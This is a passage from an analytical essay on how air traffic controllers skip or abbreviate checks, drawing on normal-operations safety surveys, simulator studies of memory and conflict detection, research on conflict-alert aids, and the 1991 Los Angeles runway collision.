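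Chris Henry worked on the survey at the University of Texas and now directs the organisation that runs it for many countries. In *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS)*, he describes a controller who clears a departing aircraft to climb through levels where other aircraft are circling in a holding pattern. The conflict alert goes off, and the controller stops the climb in time. The threats are the holding delays and a departure route that crosses the holding area. The error is noticing the conflict late, and the undesired state is that for a while nothing assures the separation of the two aircraft.

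The word "error" implies less blame here than in ordinary speech. Henry's *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) and Threat and Error Management (TEM)* lists shortcuts and workarounds as errors, along with slips, mistakes and violations. The survey therefore counts shortcuts, but groups them with unintended events.

The observers also end the observation if an incident occurs that the controller would have to report, because the session no longer counts as normal. In the early field trials, Henry found reportable incidents in 6 to 10 per cent of observations. A shortcut that contributed to one of those incidents would drop out of the results, so the survey somewhat overstates how reliably shortcuts succeed.

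### The Finnish trial

The fullest published results come from Finland, where the national operator Finavia held the first European trial in August 2006. *Finavia NOSS Trial Report* (Patterson, 2007) describes 63 observation sessions lasting 54 hours and 25 minutes in total. Six controllers observed 41 sessions at the en-route centre in Tampere, 9 with Helsinki's approach controllers and 13 in Helsinki's tower. A full survey would have needed at least 40 sessions in each of the three settings, and Patterson repeatedly warns against firm conclusions.

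The observers coded 511 threats, or more than nine an hour. At the en-route centre, the most common threat was noise in the room (61 cases), followed by distraction by another controller (29). In 24 cases there, someone other than the observed controller had not used the correct procedure or had used a non-standard one. A shortcut can thus complicate someone else's work, although the observed controllers coped with all 24 cases.

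The observers also coded 176 errors, a little over three an hour, and saw at least one in 55 of the 63 sessions. About half (91) concerned communication and about a third (56) concerned procedures. The most common specific error at the en-route centre was non-operational conversation that distracted the controller from the main task. Patterson cautions that such talk may be harmless when there is little traffic, though two of the 25 cases had further consequences.

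The en-route centre accounted for 85 per cent of the errors but only 65 per cent of the sessions. Its controllers may have made more errors, but comparisons between the settings are weak because the observers differed and the codes fitted en-route work better. Four en-route controllers did all the en-route observations, while two tower and approach controllers did nearly all the others. The tower observers complained that many codes were irrelevant to them, and they recorded more threats per session than their en-route colleagues but only a third as many errors.

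The observers coded 26 undesired states, about one every two hours. None became a reportable incident. On one tower shift, the controller had to get 25 aircraft across a runway, 13 of them with a landing aircraft less than a minute away. Several landing clearances came late as a result. The observer coded this as a lack of separation assurance and attributed it to the layout of the runways and taxiways. Most arrivals were four or five nautical miles apart, rather than the minimum three, which gave the controller some margin.

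In another case, an approach controller slowed a Finnair flight to 210 knots, but the aircraft ahead was flying much slower than that. The Finnair flight was soon four miles behind it and 100 knots faster. The controller told the crew to slow to their final approach speed, then called the tower controller to ask whether both aircraft were in sight. They were, so the three-mile minimum no longer applied. The approach controller had not planned on visual separation in advance, but used it to rescue a plan that had started to fail.

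### Which errors were skipped checks

The survey has no code for shortcuts, but it has some similar codes. The table below shows the counts from the appendix to Patterson's report and how many of the errors led to another error or an undesired state.

| Error | Times seen | Led to something further |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete briefing or coordination | 17 | 1 |
| Checklist or reference document not used, or equipment not checked | 10 | 0 |
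| No check for conflicts | 3 | 0 |
| No visual scan of the radar | 1 | 0 |
| No visual scan of the airspace, runway or taxiway | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong readback not detected | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 1 |

These 33 make up about a fifth of all the errors. Another 27 were coded "correct procedure not used", a category so broad that the observers wanted it split up, and four of those had a consequence. If all 27 were skipped checks, there would be 60 skipped checks in total, five of which (8 per cent) had a consequence.

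Controllers probably took more shortcuts than the observers recorded. Observers could code an error only if it went against a procedure or accepted good practice, and some said afterwards that they had seen poor practice they couldn't code because no published procedure forbade it. They also couldn't observe a controller's attention directly, and a glance at a runway may look much the same from behind as a proper search.

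Handovers stood out, with 29 errors occurring when controllers changed over or opened or closed a position. Thirteen of these were incomplete briefings. Observers also rated each controller's performance on a four-point scale, and the three lowest averages were for preparing to take over, briefing, and supporting the new controller afterwards. The ratings are poor evidence, since Patterson considered them the least reliable part of the survey and one recorded score is a five. But they agree with the error counts, and Henry lists weak relief briefings among the recurrent findings of the early trials.

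Controllers did much better at catching wrong readbacks. The observers recorded 18 readback errors by pilots as threats, and only one case of a controller failing to detect a wrong readback. If the 18 include that case, controllers caught the other 17. This is encouraging, given how easily people hear what they expect. But the observers may have done the same, and the data would not include an error that both the controller and the observer missed. The sample is also small. Even if the observers missed nothing, one failure in 18 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 27 per cent.

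### Who noticed the errors

The observers recorded who had noticed each of 174 errors, and nobody appeared to have noticed 109 of them (63 per cent). Yet only nine of all 176 errors (5 per cent) led to further problems, five to another error and four to an undesired state.

Patterson points out that the survey records only behaviour. An observer cannot distinguish an error that the controller missed from one that the controller noticed, judged harmless and ignored, so the survey cannot establish that controllers overlook most of their errors and are lucky. The distinction is important because a controller who leaves out a word can put it back when it matters only if they know it is missing. To tell the two kinds of error apart, someone would have to ask the controller soon after the session, a step this survey does not include.

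At the en-route centre, an executive controller, who talks to the pilots, works beside a planner, who coordinates with other sectors. Observers recorded who noticed 130 errors by executive controllers. The executives noticed 29 themselves, the planners noticed 10, and in 82 cases nobody seemed to notice. The planners may have seen others and said nothing, and they were busy with a different job. Still, the trial gives little support for relying on somebody else to catch a mistake.

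People noticed a far higher proportion of undesired states than of errors. Patterson says they detected 24 of the 26, but the accompanying table covers only 24 and lists three of those as noticed by nobody, so 21 is a safer count. Controllers seem to watch the traffic more closely than they watch their own compliance with procedure. This is a sensible way to use limited attention as long as an omission shows up in the traffic while there is still time to act.

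The average session lasted 52 minutes, but an item left out of a handover briefing might matter only an hour later, or in the next sector. The 5 per cent includes only the consequences that an observer was present to see and could connect with the error.

### Results from other countries

In the United States, the FAA held its first trial at the Minneapolis en-route centre. *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) Field Study* (Krois and Burcham, 2008) reports that controllers from Minneapolis and Cleveland began observing there in January 2008, after the FAA reached an agreement with the controllers' union. A second trial followed at Indianapolis, and the two trials produced more than 230 one-hour observations. EUROCONTROL/FAA reported an average of 5.6 threats and two errors per session, and one undesired state in every four sessions. Thirteen per cent of the errors led to an undesired state.

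Handover briefings were a strength at the American centres. Controllers completed the briefing checklist, and few undesired states were linked to handover errors. The Finnish controllers did the same task under the same general pressure to save time, so the difference suggests that this pressure does not inevitably lead to incomplete briefings. Local habits, training or a better checklist may explain the difference, but the published summary does not identify the cause.

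Kwan (2007), in *Management of Threats and Errors in Normal Operations of Assistant Controllers*, studied assistant controllers in Hong Kong, who process flight data and coordinate with other units. Kwan observed 24 sessions totalling almost 116 hours, from an arm's length behind each participant, and recorded 286 threats, about 225 errors and three undesired states. Nobody on duty or nearby noticed 71.6 per cent of the errors, and 98.7 per cent had no consequence. However, the observer twice pointed out an error that would otherwise have become an undesired state.

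| | Finland | Minneapolis and Indianapolis | Hong Kong assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time observed | 54 hours | over 230 hours | 116 hours |
| Threats per hour | 9.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Errors per hour | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Hours per undesired state | 2 | 4 | 39 |
| Errors leading to an undesired state | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Errors nobody seemed to notice | 63% | not reported | 72% |

An error was about six times as likely to lead to an undesired state in the American trials as in the Finnish one. Part of the gap could come from what the observers recorded, since counting more trivial errors lowers the percentage that lead to an undesired state. But that can't explain the whole gap, because errors led to an undesired state about once every four hours in the American trials and once every 14 hours in Finland, and trivial errors don't affect those rates. The American sectors may have been busier,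 or the observers may have applied the definition of an undesired state differently. In all three places most errors did no harm, but the exact percentage from one place doesn't apply to the others.

Kwan also tried to separate deliberate departures from accidental ones, and classed 60 of the errors (26.7 per cent) as intentional non-compliance. The share was 40 per cent for communication errors, 25 per cent for procedural errors and 7 per cent for equipment errors. These figures rest on one observer's judgement of other people's intentions, but they suggest that Hollnagel and his critics are both partly right, because a sizeable minority of the errors were deliberate.

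In all 24 sessions, the assistant failed to sign on to the equipment. Since nobody followed this rule, the most likely explanation is that assistants found it pointless. By contrast, Kwan saw 12 failures to cross-check the information on a strip or transfer slip, all in five sessions. That looks more like a habit of certain people, or a feature of certain shifts, than a result of demands that everyone in the job faces.

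Kwan found almost no relationship between assistants' years in the job and their rate of violations (a rank correlation of 0.095 among 23 people), although experienced assistants should break more rules if people learn shortcuts through years of getting away with them. With so few participants, the correlation would have had to be about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so Kwan could have missed a moderate effect.

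Australia has used the survey for longer. Flight Safety Australia's *Communication threats and errors for air traffic control* summarises five rounds that the national operator, Airservices, carried out between 2012 and 2017. They covered en-route centres, towers and the units that handle traffic around large airports. Communication errors were the most frequent kind in every round. Among en-route and tower controllers, the most common communication error was failing to use a required checklist, while controllers handling traffic around large airports most often departed from standard phraseology. Very few of the errors led to another error or an undesired state. The article gives no counts, but the five rounds confirm what the Finnish trial found in two weeks, that controllers often leave checklists unused, usually without consequence.

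According to Henry, the survey's archive holds more than 6,000 observations from ten countries. That is still far too few to measure the risk of an accident. If each one-hour session included ten aircraft, the archive would cover 60,000 flight hours, a fifth of what a single controller would see in a thirty-year career. The surveys can show that shortcuts seldom cause trouble within the hour, but not that a particular shortcut is safe enough to keep.

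### A survey of good practice

NATS, the main air traffic company in the United Kingdom, instead bases its Day to Day survey on techniques that experienced controllers consider good practice. Observers record how consistently controllers use them. EUROCONTROL and the FAA list five areas in the survey.

- Visual scanning means moving the eyes and head actively to gather information and check on aircraft.
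- Active listening includes attending to what a pilot says, understanding it and remembering it.
- Defensive controlling means arranging traffic so that it stays safe even if a pilot, driver or colleague doesn't do as expected.
- "Write as you speak, read as you listen" is a routine for marking the strip while giving an instruction and reading it back against the pilot's reply.
- Strip management means keeping the strips in order and up to date.

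The fourth is a good example of a check that takes little extra effort. The controller has to write down the clearance and listen to the readback anyway. Reading the strip during the readback lets the controller compare the pilot's words with a written record instead of with memory.

An observer covers only one or two areas in a session, rates how far the controller used each technique, and notes the traffic load, its complexity and the weather. Afterwards the two discuss the session, and the controller can explain an omission, which is not possible in the Normal Operations Safety Survey.

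Incident reports at one NATS unit showed a recurring pattern of errors, which staff initially blamed on how controllers handled their strips. After comparing the reports with the survey observations and talking to the controllers concerned, staff concluded that the root cause was how controllers scanned both the radar and the strips. Stricter rules about strips would have added work without fixing the problem, because a controller can keep a tidy strip board and still not look at the right strip at the right moment. NATS then began eye-tracking experiments to find the trouble spots in the sector and the best ways of scanning them.

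According to the same white paper, results from more than 1,000 sets of observations map "almost exactly" onto units' incident records. This would matter because ordinary shifts would then reveal the same weaknesses as incidents, and sooner. But the paper gives no statistic for the match and doesn't say whether the analysts had already seen the incident records when they interpreted the observations. In a convincing test, analysts would use the observations to predict a unit's incidents before seeing its records.

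NATS and the Irish Aviation Authority also used the survey where their airspaces meet. In February 2009 observers watched controllers at Swanwick, in southern England, and in July they watched controllers at Shannon for three days, mostly in moderate traffic. At Shannon they rated most of the good practices as always or mostly present. Results were mixed on whether the controllers at each end of a call identified themselves fully. Controllers who speak to each other all day have a reason to skip this, since it will usually be clear who is calling.

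### Why controllers adapt

Some survey teams then asked why controllers were leaving something out. The reasons tend to have more to do with the surrounding work than with the controllers' attitudes.

In a case described by Henry, tower controllers did not always scan the runway before clearing aircraft to take off or land, and spent too little time watching movements on the airfield. The observers found that unnecessary automatic computer messages and a local procedure requiring controllers to sort the flight strips kept them looking down. Managers had the messages filtered out and gave the sorting to an assistant. They also stressed runway monitoring in refresher training and proficiency checks. This closely fits Hollnagel's account, since the controllers were spending time meant for looking out of the window on other tasks that were also compulsory, and a reminder to scan would not have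 reduced that work.

A second case had the opposite outcome. In about half of the observations at one tower position, the controller gave departing aircraft a heading without first coordinating it with the departure controller, which the procedure required. The managers reviewed the practice, decided it was safe and efficient, and wrote it into a formal agreement between the two units, so the tower controllers were no longer breaking a rule.

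In both cases, the data showed that controllers often omitted a required step, and the flights presumably went smoothly. The cases differed in what the omitted step protected against. An unscanned runway may have an aircraft on it, whereas a departure heading that both controllers already expect needs little discussion. Counting errors would not have revealed this difference, and managers who simply enforced the procedures, or simply trusted the controllers, would have got one of the two cases wrong.

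Equipment can also lead people to check less. In the Finnish trial, observers at the en-route centre recorded nine false conflict alerts, and Henry lists frequent false alarms among the recurring findings elsewhere. Controllers lose time on false alerts if they have to look into every one, but if they learn to dismiss alerts quickly, they may dismiss a real one.

### Watched controllers and traffic load

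The controllers in these surveys knew that an observer was sitting behind them. Henry uses the term "angel performance" for the way controllers work during a formal check, and contrasts it with how they work when nobody is watching. An observer sees something in between, depending on how far the controllers trust the promise that nobody will be punished. People may tidy up their work in front of a colleague as well as an examiner, so EUROCONTROL/FAA are too optimistic when they state that these surveys avoid the problem because they do not test competence.

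Being watched seems to have had a limited effect on the controllers' behaviour. None of the Finnish controllers the observers approached refused to take part, and the observers still saw errors in 87 per cent of sessions. When Henry presented survey results to the controllers who had been observed, one reaction was "You've got us". The staff who check and audit controllers were more surprised than other groups, probably because they usually see controllers on their best behaviour. Any remaining bias most likely makes the recorded number of shortcuts too low.

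A more serious gap is that none of these studies directly tests Hollnagel's prediction that controllers check less as demand rises, although observers on ordinary shifts are well placed to do so. The Finnish report does not break down errors by traffic load, and its observers asked for a form that would record the load consistently. The British observers did note the load, but the published case studies don't relate it to omissions. In Hong Kong, Kwan found no significant difference in errors between shifts or between sectors, but the sector comparison had only four sessions in each group, and shifts and sectors are at best rough proxies for traffic.

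Load is also hard to separate from the other conditions of a busy hour, when a controller has more aircraft to handle, a more crowded frequency, more interruptions and perhaps more noise in the room. Edwards (2013), in *Human Performance in Air Traffic Control*, notes that earlier research mostly related single factors to performance.

To test the prediction that traffic makes controllers less thorough, observers would need to count the checks that controllers made as well as the ones they omitted. Even if traffic is recorded carefully, errors per hour, the usual measure in these surveys, can make controllers seem less thorough in heavy traffic when they are more thorough. Suppose each clearance requires one check, and a controller omits three checks in an hour with 60 clearances and two in an hour with 20. The controller omits more checks in the busy hour but a smaller share of them, 5 per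 cent compared with 10 per cent in the quiet hour.

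## Experiments on judging traffic by habit and resemblance

Researchers can separate the effects of traffic and routine more easily in a simulator than on a real shift. They can add aircraft while keeping the rest of the task the same, or keep traffic low and make it repetitive. They also set the number of checks required, so they can calculate the share that people miss. If people miss a larger share in heavy traffic, that supports Hollnagel's prediction. If they also miss checks in light traffic, routine must be part of the explanation.

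### Forgetting to make an exception

The psychologist Shayne Loft and his colleagues study how people in simulated air traffic control forget to deviate from a routine. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), 78 students each managed a simplified en-route sector. They accepted arriving aircraft, changed altitudes to prevent conflicts, and handed off departing aircraft by clicking on them and pressing the H key. Once in every five-minute trial, a message told them to hand off one aircraft with an arrow key instead. They had to remember this for 37, 77 or 117 seconds while managing the other traffic. Fewer than 8 per cent of handoffs required the arrow key.

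The researchers analysed 70 of the students, leaving out four who did not finish and four who almost never got the exception right. The longer the students had to wait, the more often they pressed H out of habit. If the researchers coded the three waiting times in the usual way, their estimate implies that the odds of this error were about 2.5 times as high after 117 seconds as after 37. The general level of traffic did not vary, so this is evidence for an effect of routine without extra load. However, a longer wait gave the memory more time to fade and ordinary handoffs more time to reinforce the habit, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

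Pressing an arrow key is no slower than pressing H, so the students gained nothing by pressing the wrong key. The only effort they could save was checking at each handoff whether the aircraft was the exception, and that effort was small. Routine handoffs took 3.04 seconds on average when students had no exception to remember and 3.11 seconds when they did, perhaps because they were then inspecting each aircraft a little more closely. Remembering an exception also seems to have taken attention away from other work. Students detected 88 per cent of conflicts when they had no exception in mind and 82 per cent when they did.

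In half the trials, the students managed a different sector for 27 seconds before returning to their own. The interruption made no measurable difference to how often they forgot the exception, although 70 per cent of them said afterwards that the exception was the task that interruptions made hardest. Wilson and colleagues suggest that seeing the original display again reminded the students what they had to do. In an earlier experiment, interruptions did cause delays and errors when students had to deal with a postponed conflict immediately afterwards.

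Researchers at NASA had already tested the effect of load directly. In *Prospective Memory in Dynamic Environments*, Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001) asked 28 students to guide dots representing aircraft around a circuit of waypoints. In each seven-minute trial, the student received three instructions, each to send a certain aircraft to an alternative waypoint one, three or five minutes later. The screen showed either three aircraft or seven to eight. Another 20 students did the same task while listening to a recorded magazine article and repeating it aloud.

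| | 3 aircraft | 7 or 8 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions sent the usual way, students silent | 7–8% | 17–22% |
| Exceptions sent the usual way, students repeating speech | 17–20% | 28–34% |
| Routine responses correct, students silent | 77% | 72% |
| Routine responses correct, students repeating speech | 81% | 70% |

The error rates in the first two rows cover only instructions that the student could still recall correctly at the end of the trial. The students therefore knew what they were supposed to do but did the usual thing instead. Some did so even with only three aircraft and no distractions, so this kind of error can happen without a heavy workload.

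Extra traffic more than doubled the error rate among the silent students, which supports the prediction that load makes people less thorough. But every trial had three exceptions, however many aircraft there were, so exceptions were rarer in heavy traffic and the students had more practice at the usual response between one exception and the next. Some of the increase in errors may come from a stronger habit rather than from having less time.

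Repeating speech made students forget more exceptions but had no consistent effect on their routine work, so a supervisor watching only the routine work would have missed the problem. In the Finnish survey, distracting conversation seldom had visible consequences. The experiment suggests that such talk may cause harm on the rare flight that needs different treatment, although repeating an article word for word is probably more demanding than chatting to a colleague.

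In *Varying the Complexity of the Prospective Memory Decision Process*, participants in a simulation forgot more exceptions when they had to consider more features of the display to identify the aircraft concerned. For a controller, "hold flight 123" would be a simpler exception than "hold any aircraft of this type that is climbing and heading east".

These error rates don't apply directly to professionals. Wilson told PsyPost, in *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, that expert controllers would forget postponed tasks far less often than his students. But Stone and colleagues cite interviews from 1992 in which half of a large group of controllers reported at least one memory lapse that had let two aircraft come unacceptably close. In *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026) add another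 limitation, that researchers have rarely varied the difficulty of the exception and of the main task in the same study.

### Judging a new pair by an old one

People can also rely on routine to judge whether two aircraft are in danger. In *The Influence of Memory for Prior Instances on Performance*, Loft, Humphreys and Neal (2004) ran three experiments in which participants saw certain pairs of aircraft either conflict repeatedly or pass safely every time. Participants then judged new pairs, some of which resembled the old ones.

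Participants detected a conflict between a new pair of aircraft faster when the pair resembled one that had repeatedly conflicted, but took longer and missed some conflicts when it resembled a pair that had always passed safely. Because the difference was in the participants' earlier experience, these results support the idea that routine affects conflict detection even without an increase in load.

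The participants were using something like Hollnagel's rule "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y". The experiments are among the best support for his claim that success and failure have the same source, because relying on resemblance helped participants detect some conflicts faster and made them miss others. Controllers who ignored their experience to avoid those misses would also lose the faster detections, which someone who looked only at the missed conflicts might overlook.

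Controllers working a real sector see nearly all pairs of aircraft pass safely, some only because a controller turned one aircraft or stopped its climb. If the controller later remembers the safe outcome but not the instruction that produced it, a similar pair may look safer than it is. The experiments did not test this, because participants learned from outcomes they hadn't influenced.

Experienced controllers still have good reason to judge traffic by resemblance. Wilson and colleagues point out that controllers learn which events regularly occur at particular places in their sector, and that this greatly reduces the mental work of managing it. Students who see a generic sector for a few hours don't have this knowledge. Professionals may therefore judge familiar traffic better than the students did, but they may also depend more on the traffic staying familiar.

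### Where controllers look and when they stop

A thorough search for conflicts would compare every aircraft with every other. With 11 aircraft there are 55 pairs, and with 17 there are 136, so the work grows much faster than the traffic. Controllers can't calculate the future distance between every pair, so they need a quick way to rule most of them out.

Controllers generally do this in three steps, according to the research that Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues review in *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*.

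1. They compare altitudes to see whether the aircraft are vertically separated.
2. They project the paths forward to see whether these come too close.
3. They use speeds and distances to estimate whether the aircraft will be in the same place at the same time.

Comparing altitudes first saves effort because it is easy and often enough to tell whether two aircraft will conflict. If both are in level flight and at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, the controller can stop there without reducing safety, provided that the displayed altitudes are correct and neither aircraft is about to climb or descend.

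Meyer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 13 licensed Swedish controllers, who had nearly 17 years' experience on average. In the scenario they analysed, a Boeing 737 and a Boeing 777 were due to cross at the same level about six minutes after the start. Two other aircraft flew 1,000 feet above and below them and got in the way of the obvious solution of making one of the pair climb or descend. Afterwards each controller watched a video of the radar screen that marked where they had been looking, and explained what they had been doing.

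The controllers differed widely in what information they considered, when they used it and how they resolved the conflict. They used the most kinds of information when weighing possible solutions. Meyer and colleagues refer to Hollnagel's trade-off to describe the next step, when the controller must stop evaluating options and carry one out.

This variety makes it harder to define a full check. The 13 experienced controllers approached one simple conflict in such different ways that an observer who sees a controller look at less information can't assume the controller has taken a shortcut. The researchers also collected explanations, which the ordinary-shift surveys lack, but people who watch a video of their own gaze may give reasons they did not have at the time. The analysis covers one short scenario and doesn't compare light with heavy traffic, or familiar with unfamiliar patterns, so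 it supports neither explanation of why controllers take shortcuts.

A judgement task shows more clearly when controllers stop calculating and act. In *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007), 13 Australian controllers with an average of 15 years' experience and seven trainees with one year of training each judged 36 pairs of converging aircraft flying at the same level. For each pair, they said whether they would intervene to keep the two aircraft apart. At their current speeds, 12 pairs would come within the five-nautical-mile minimum and the rest would pass 6 to 20 miles apart.

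Both the experienced controllers and the trainees always chose to intervene when the predicted distance was below five miles. When it was larger, the experienced controllers were more likely to intervene, although this was unnecessary by the numbers on the screen.

Loft and colleagues explain this with a model in which controllers allow for errors in each aircraft's predicted speed. The model assumes that experts allow for about 2 per cent either way and trainees for 1 per cent, with some random variation. Suppose two aircraft flying at 450 knots will cross at right angles in about ten minutes. Each has 75 nautical miles to fly, so a 2 per cent error in speed moves it by 1.5 miles. If one is early and the other late, they could pass about 2 miles closer than predicted. An expert would therefore intervene if the predicted distance was less than about 7 miles, and a trainee if it was less than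 about 6.

The model closely matched both groups' decisions, but this is weak evidence that controllers think this way, because the researchers described the study as a way of calibrating the model. The trainees may also simply have trusted the prediction tools too much, as Loft and colleagues acknowledge.

The results agree with those of Bisseret, who reported in 1981 that only 30 per cent of the pairs on which experts intervened would have broken the minimum. Bisseret concluded that experts judge roughly and intervene rather than spend time on exact calculations. This is a shortcut in Hollnagel's sense, although it makes the traffic safer. The controller saves time, but the crew may have to take a longer route or fly at a less efficient altitude.

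Both studies suggest that a less thorough judgement is not necessarily more dangerous. The danger depends on what the controller does when unsure. An expert who thinks two aircraft might pass close together and separates them has skipped a calculation but still guarded against a conflict. The risk is greater if the controller never suspects the pair, as could happen if it resembles many that passed safely. Loft and colleagues presented each pair alone, so nobody in their study could overlook one. They also asked participants to imagine being moderately busy but did not vary the workload, so their results don't show whether workload makes controllers more or less cautious.

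### Monitoring traffic that others control

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a system called Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart. Controllers would mostly monitor the traffic and step in if something went wrong. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, psychologists at the Catholic University of America, tested how well controllers would detect conflicts in this role.

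*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of their 2001 experiment, lists 14 certified controllers, although the original abstract lists 18. Each worked with moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and heavy traffic, averaging 17. They detected conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them in one condition, and only clicked a button when they detected one in the other. The researchers used the same traffic patterns in both conditions but changed the call signs and rotated the sector so that controllers wouldn't recognise the patterns.

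Controllers missed about 15 per cent of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic, which had just over 50 per cent more aircraft. Whether they were managing the traffic or only monitoring it made no significant difference.

In heavy traffic, controllers noticed the conflicts they did detect almost two minutes (117.5 seconds) later when they were only monitoring than when they were in control. An aircraft at cruising speed covers about 15 nautical miles in that time, three times the usual minimum distance between aircraft. In moderate traffic, monitoring caused no delay.

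The experiment clearly supports an effect of load, but it doesn't show that controllers were taking shortcuts. They may have examined each pair just as carefully and run out of time before reaching the important one. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to record which pairs each controller examined and for how long. Routine alone also doesn't explain the effect of monitoring, because that effect appeared only in heavy traffic.

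Controllers reported no significant difference in workload between active control and monitoring, so a heavier workload doesn't explain the delay. A more likely reason is that giving instructions keeps a controller familiar with the traffic. Controllers recalled 17 per cent of altitudes correctly after active control and 6 per cent after monitoring, but this difference was only marginally significant, and both figures are low.

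A miss rate of 65 per cent would be disastrous in real operations, but Loft and colleagues doubt that it would occur there. They point out that researchers in experiments of this kind told controllers to count a pair as a conflict only if it would break the separation minimum, and often gave them no prediction tools. In normal work, controllers would also intervene on doubtful pairs. The participants were also unused to traffic without fixed routes. These objections cast more doubt on the 65 per cent figure than on the comparison between light and heavy traffic, because the instructions were the same in both conditions.

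### Conflict-detection aids and false alerts

Planners hoped that computers would help controllers with Free Flight by predicting conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested such an aid with experienced controllers in two simulator experiments. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

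The controllers seem to have let the computer do part of their search, much as they might rely on a colleague under the rule "It has been checked earlier by someone else". The evidence is limited to a single conflict. Load alone would not explain this reliance, since an aid is supposed to leave more time for checking. According to Meyer and colleagues, an eye-tracking study by Swedish researchers during a competence exercise in 2014 indicated a similar possible trade-off between scanning the traffic independently and using a conflict-detection tool.

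An unreliable aid can still be worth having. As a hypothetical example, suppose controllers working by hand detect 85 per cent of conflicts. With an aid, they detect 98 per cent of the conflicts it flags but only 60 per cent of those it misses, because they search less carefully themselves. If the aid misses one conflict in twenty, they detect about 96 per cent overall, but they do worse than they would by hand on the conflicts the aid misses, where they are the only protection. Managers who looked only at average performance would not see this weakness.

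False alerts may create the opposite problem by leading controllers to trust the system too little, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this effect in real operations. They used radar data around 495 conflict alerts at en-route centres in the United States to work out which alerts were false and how controllers responded. Nearly half were false.

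Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, which means they had already noticed the problem.

This is good evidence against the idea that every false alert makes controllers less likely to respond to a true one. Counting ignored alerts as skipped checks is also misleading, because a controller who has just examined a pair of aircraft and found it safe has no need to react when the computer flags it a moment later. The field study therefore does not support the idea that load or routine leads controllers to take shortcuts, at least for controllers who were already watching the traffic.

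This is weaker evidence about a controller who hasn't seen the conflict and depends on the alert to notice it. Such cases are rare, so a few hundred alerts may include hardly any. The centres also differed in ways other than their share of false alerts, and radar data can't show whether a controller who did nothing had assessed the alert or dismissed it out of habit. To test that directly, researchers could give controllers in a simulator many false alerts and then a true one for a pair of aircraft they had not yet examined, in both light and heavy traffic.

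## The 1991 runway collision at Los Angeles

On the evening of 1 February 1991, a tower controller at Los Angeles International Airport sent a small airliner onto a runway to wait for take-off. About a minute later, she forgot it was there and cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. Her lapse resembles those of the students who forgot an exception in simulated traffic. The collision killed all 12 people on the small airliner and 22 on the 737. Another passenger died 31 days later, too late to be counted in the official toll of 34.

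The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991) traces the accident partly to the tower managers' decision, a year earlier, to remove a check from routine work.

### The controller's last three minutes

The woman on duty was a local controller, the tower controller responsible for the runways. She handled the two northern runways, both used for arrivals and departures, as well as the helicopters. A separate ground controller directs aircraft along the taxiways.

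SkyWest flight 5569 was a Fairchild Metroliner, a propeller aircraft with up to 19 seats. Its crew wanted to start their take-off from taxiway 45, partway along runway 24 left, instead of taxiing to the end. Another airline, Wings West, had two Metroliners nearby. Flight 5006 was waiting to cross the runway, and flight 5072 was taxiing out to depart. The 737, USAir flight 1493, was arriving from Columbus, Ohio.

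| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:03:38 | SkyWest's crew ask to depart from taxiway 45. The controller tells them to wait beside the runway. |
| 6:04:11 | She tells Wings West 5006 to cross the runway and gets no answer. |
| 6:04:33 | USAir's crew call for the first time. She does not reply. |
| 6:04:44 | She sends SkyWest onto the runway to wait while other traffic crosses. |
| 6:05:16 | Wings West 5006 is back in contact. She clears it to cross and says that traffic will hold in position. |
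| 6:05:29 | USAir's crew call again. |
| 6:05:48 | She asks Southwest 725, another departure, to confirm that it is still off the runway. |
| 6:05:53 | She clears USAir to land. |
| 6:06:08 | Wings West 5072 reports ready for take-off. She has no flight strip for it. |
| 6:06:20 | Its crew tell her they are at the full-length end of the runway. |
| 6:06:59 | USAir hits SkyWest just after touching down. |

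The crew of Wings West 5006 had left the controller's frequency by mistake. She called them four times in 41 seconds, and SkyWest could not take off until they had crossed the runway. When they came back, they and the controller exchanged a few more transmissions to explain and apologise. She then addressed them as "Sundance 518", an aircraft she had sent to the southern runways more than four minutes earlier. The NTSB believes she forgot SkyWest during this exchange.

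At 6:05:16 the controller told Wings West that an aircraft was waiting on the runway, so she still knew it was there. The obvious next step was to clear SkyWest for take-off once the crossing was complete. She never did, and at 6:05:53 she cleared USAir to land.

The NTSB names the controller's search for the missing strip as a second distraction that led to the accident, and its analysis describes the search before the landing clearance. In the transcript in the same report, the clearance comes first. She cleared USAir to land 15 seconds before Wings West 5072 called, so the search can't explain the clearance.

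The search for the missing strip may explain why she didn't correct her mistake. Under the separation rule, SkyWest had to be gone by the time USAir crossed the start of the runway, most of a minute after the clearance. Until then she could have cleared SkyWest for takeoff or told USAir to abandon the landing. The NTSB concluded that she had mistaken Wings West 5072 for SkyWest. At 6:06:20 the Wings West crew told her where they were, which was a clue that theirs was the Metroliner at the end of the runway and that SkyWest was somewhere else. But she was already asking her supervisor about the strip, which was later found at another position in the tower, misfiled among clearances that hadn't been issued yet.

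### The check that managers removed

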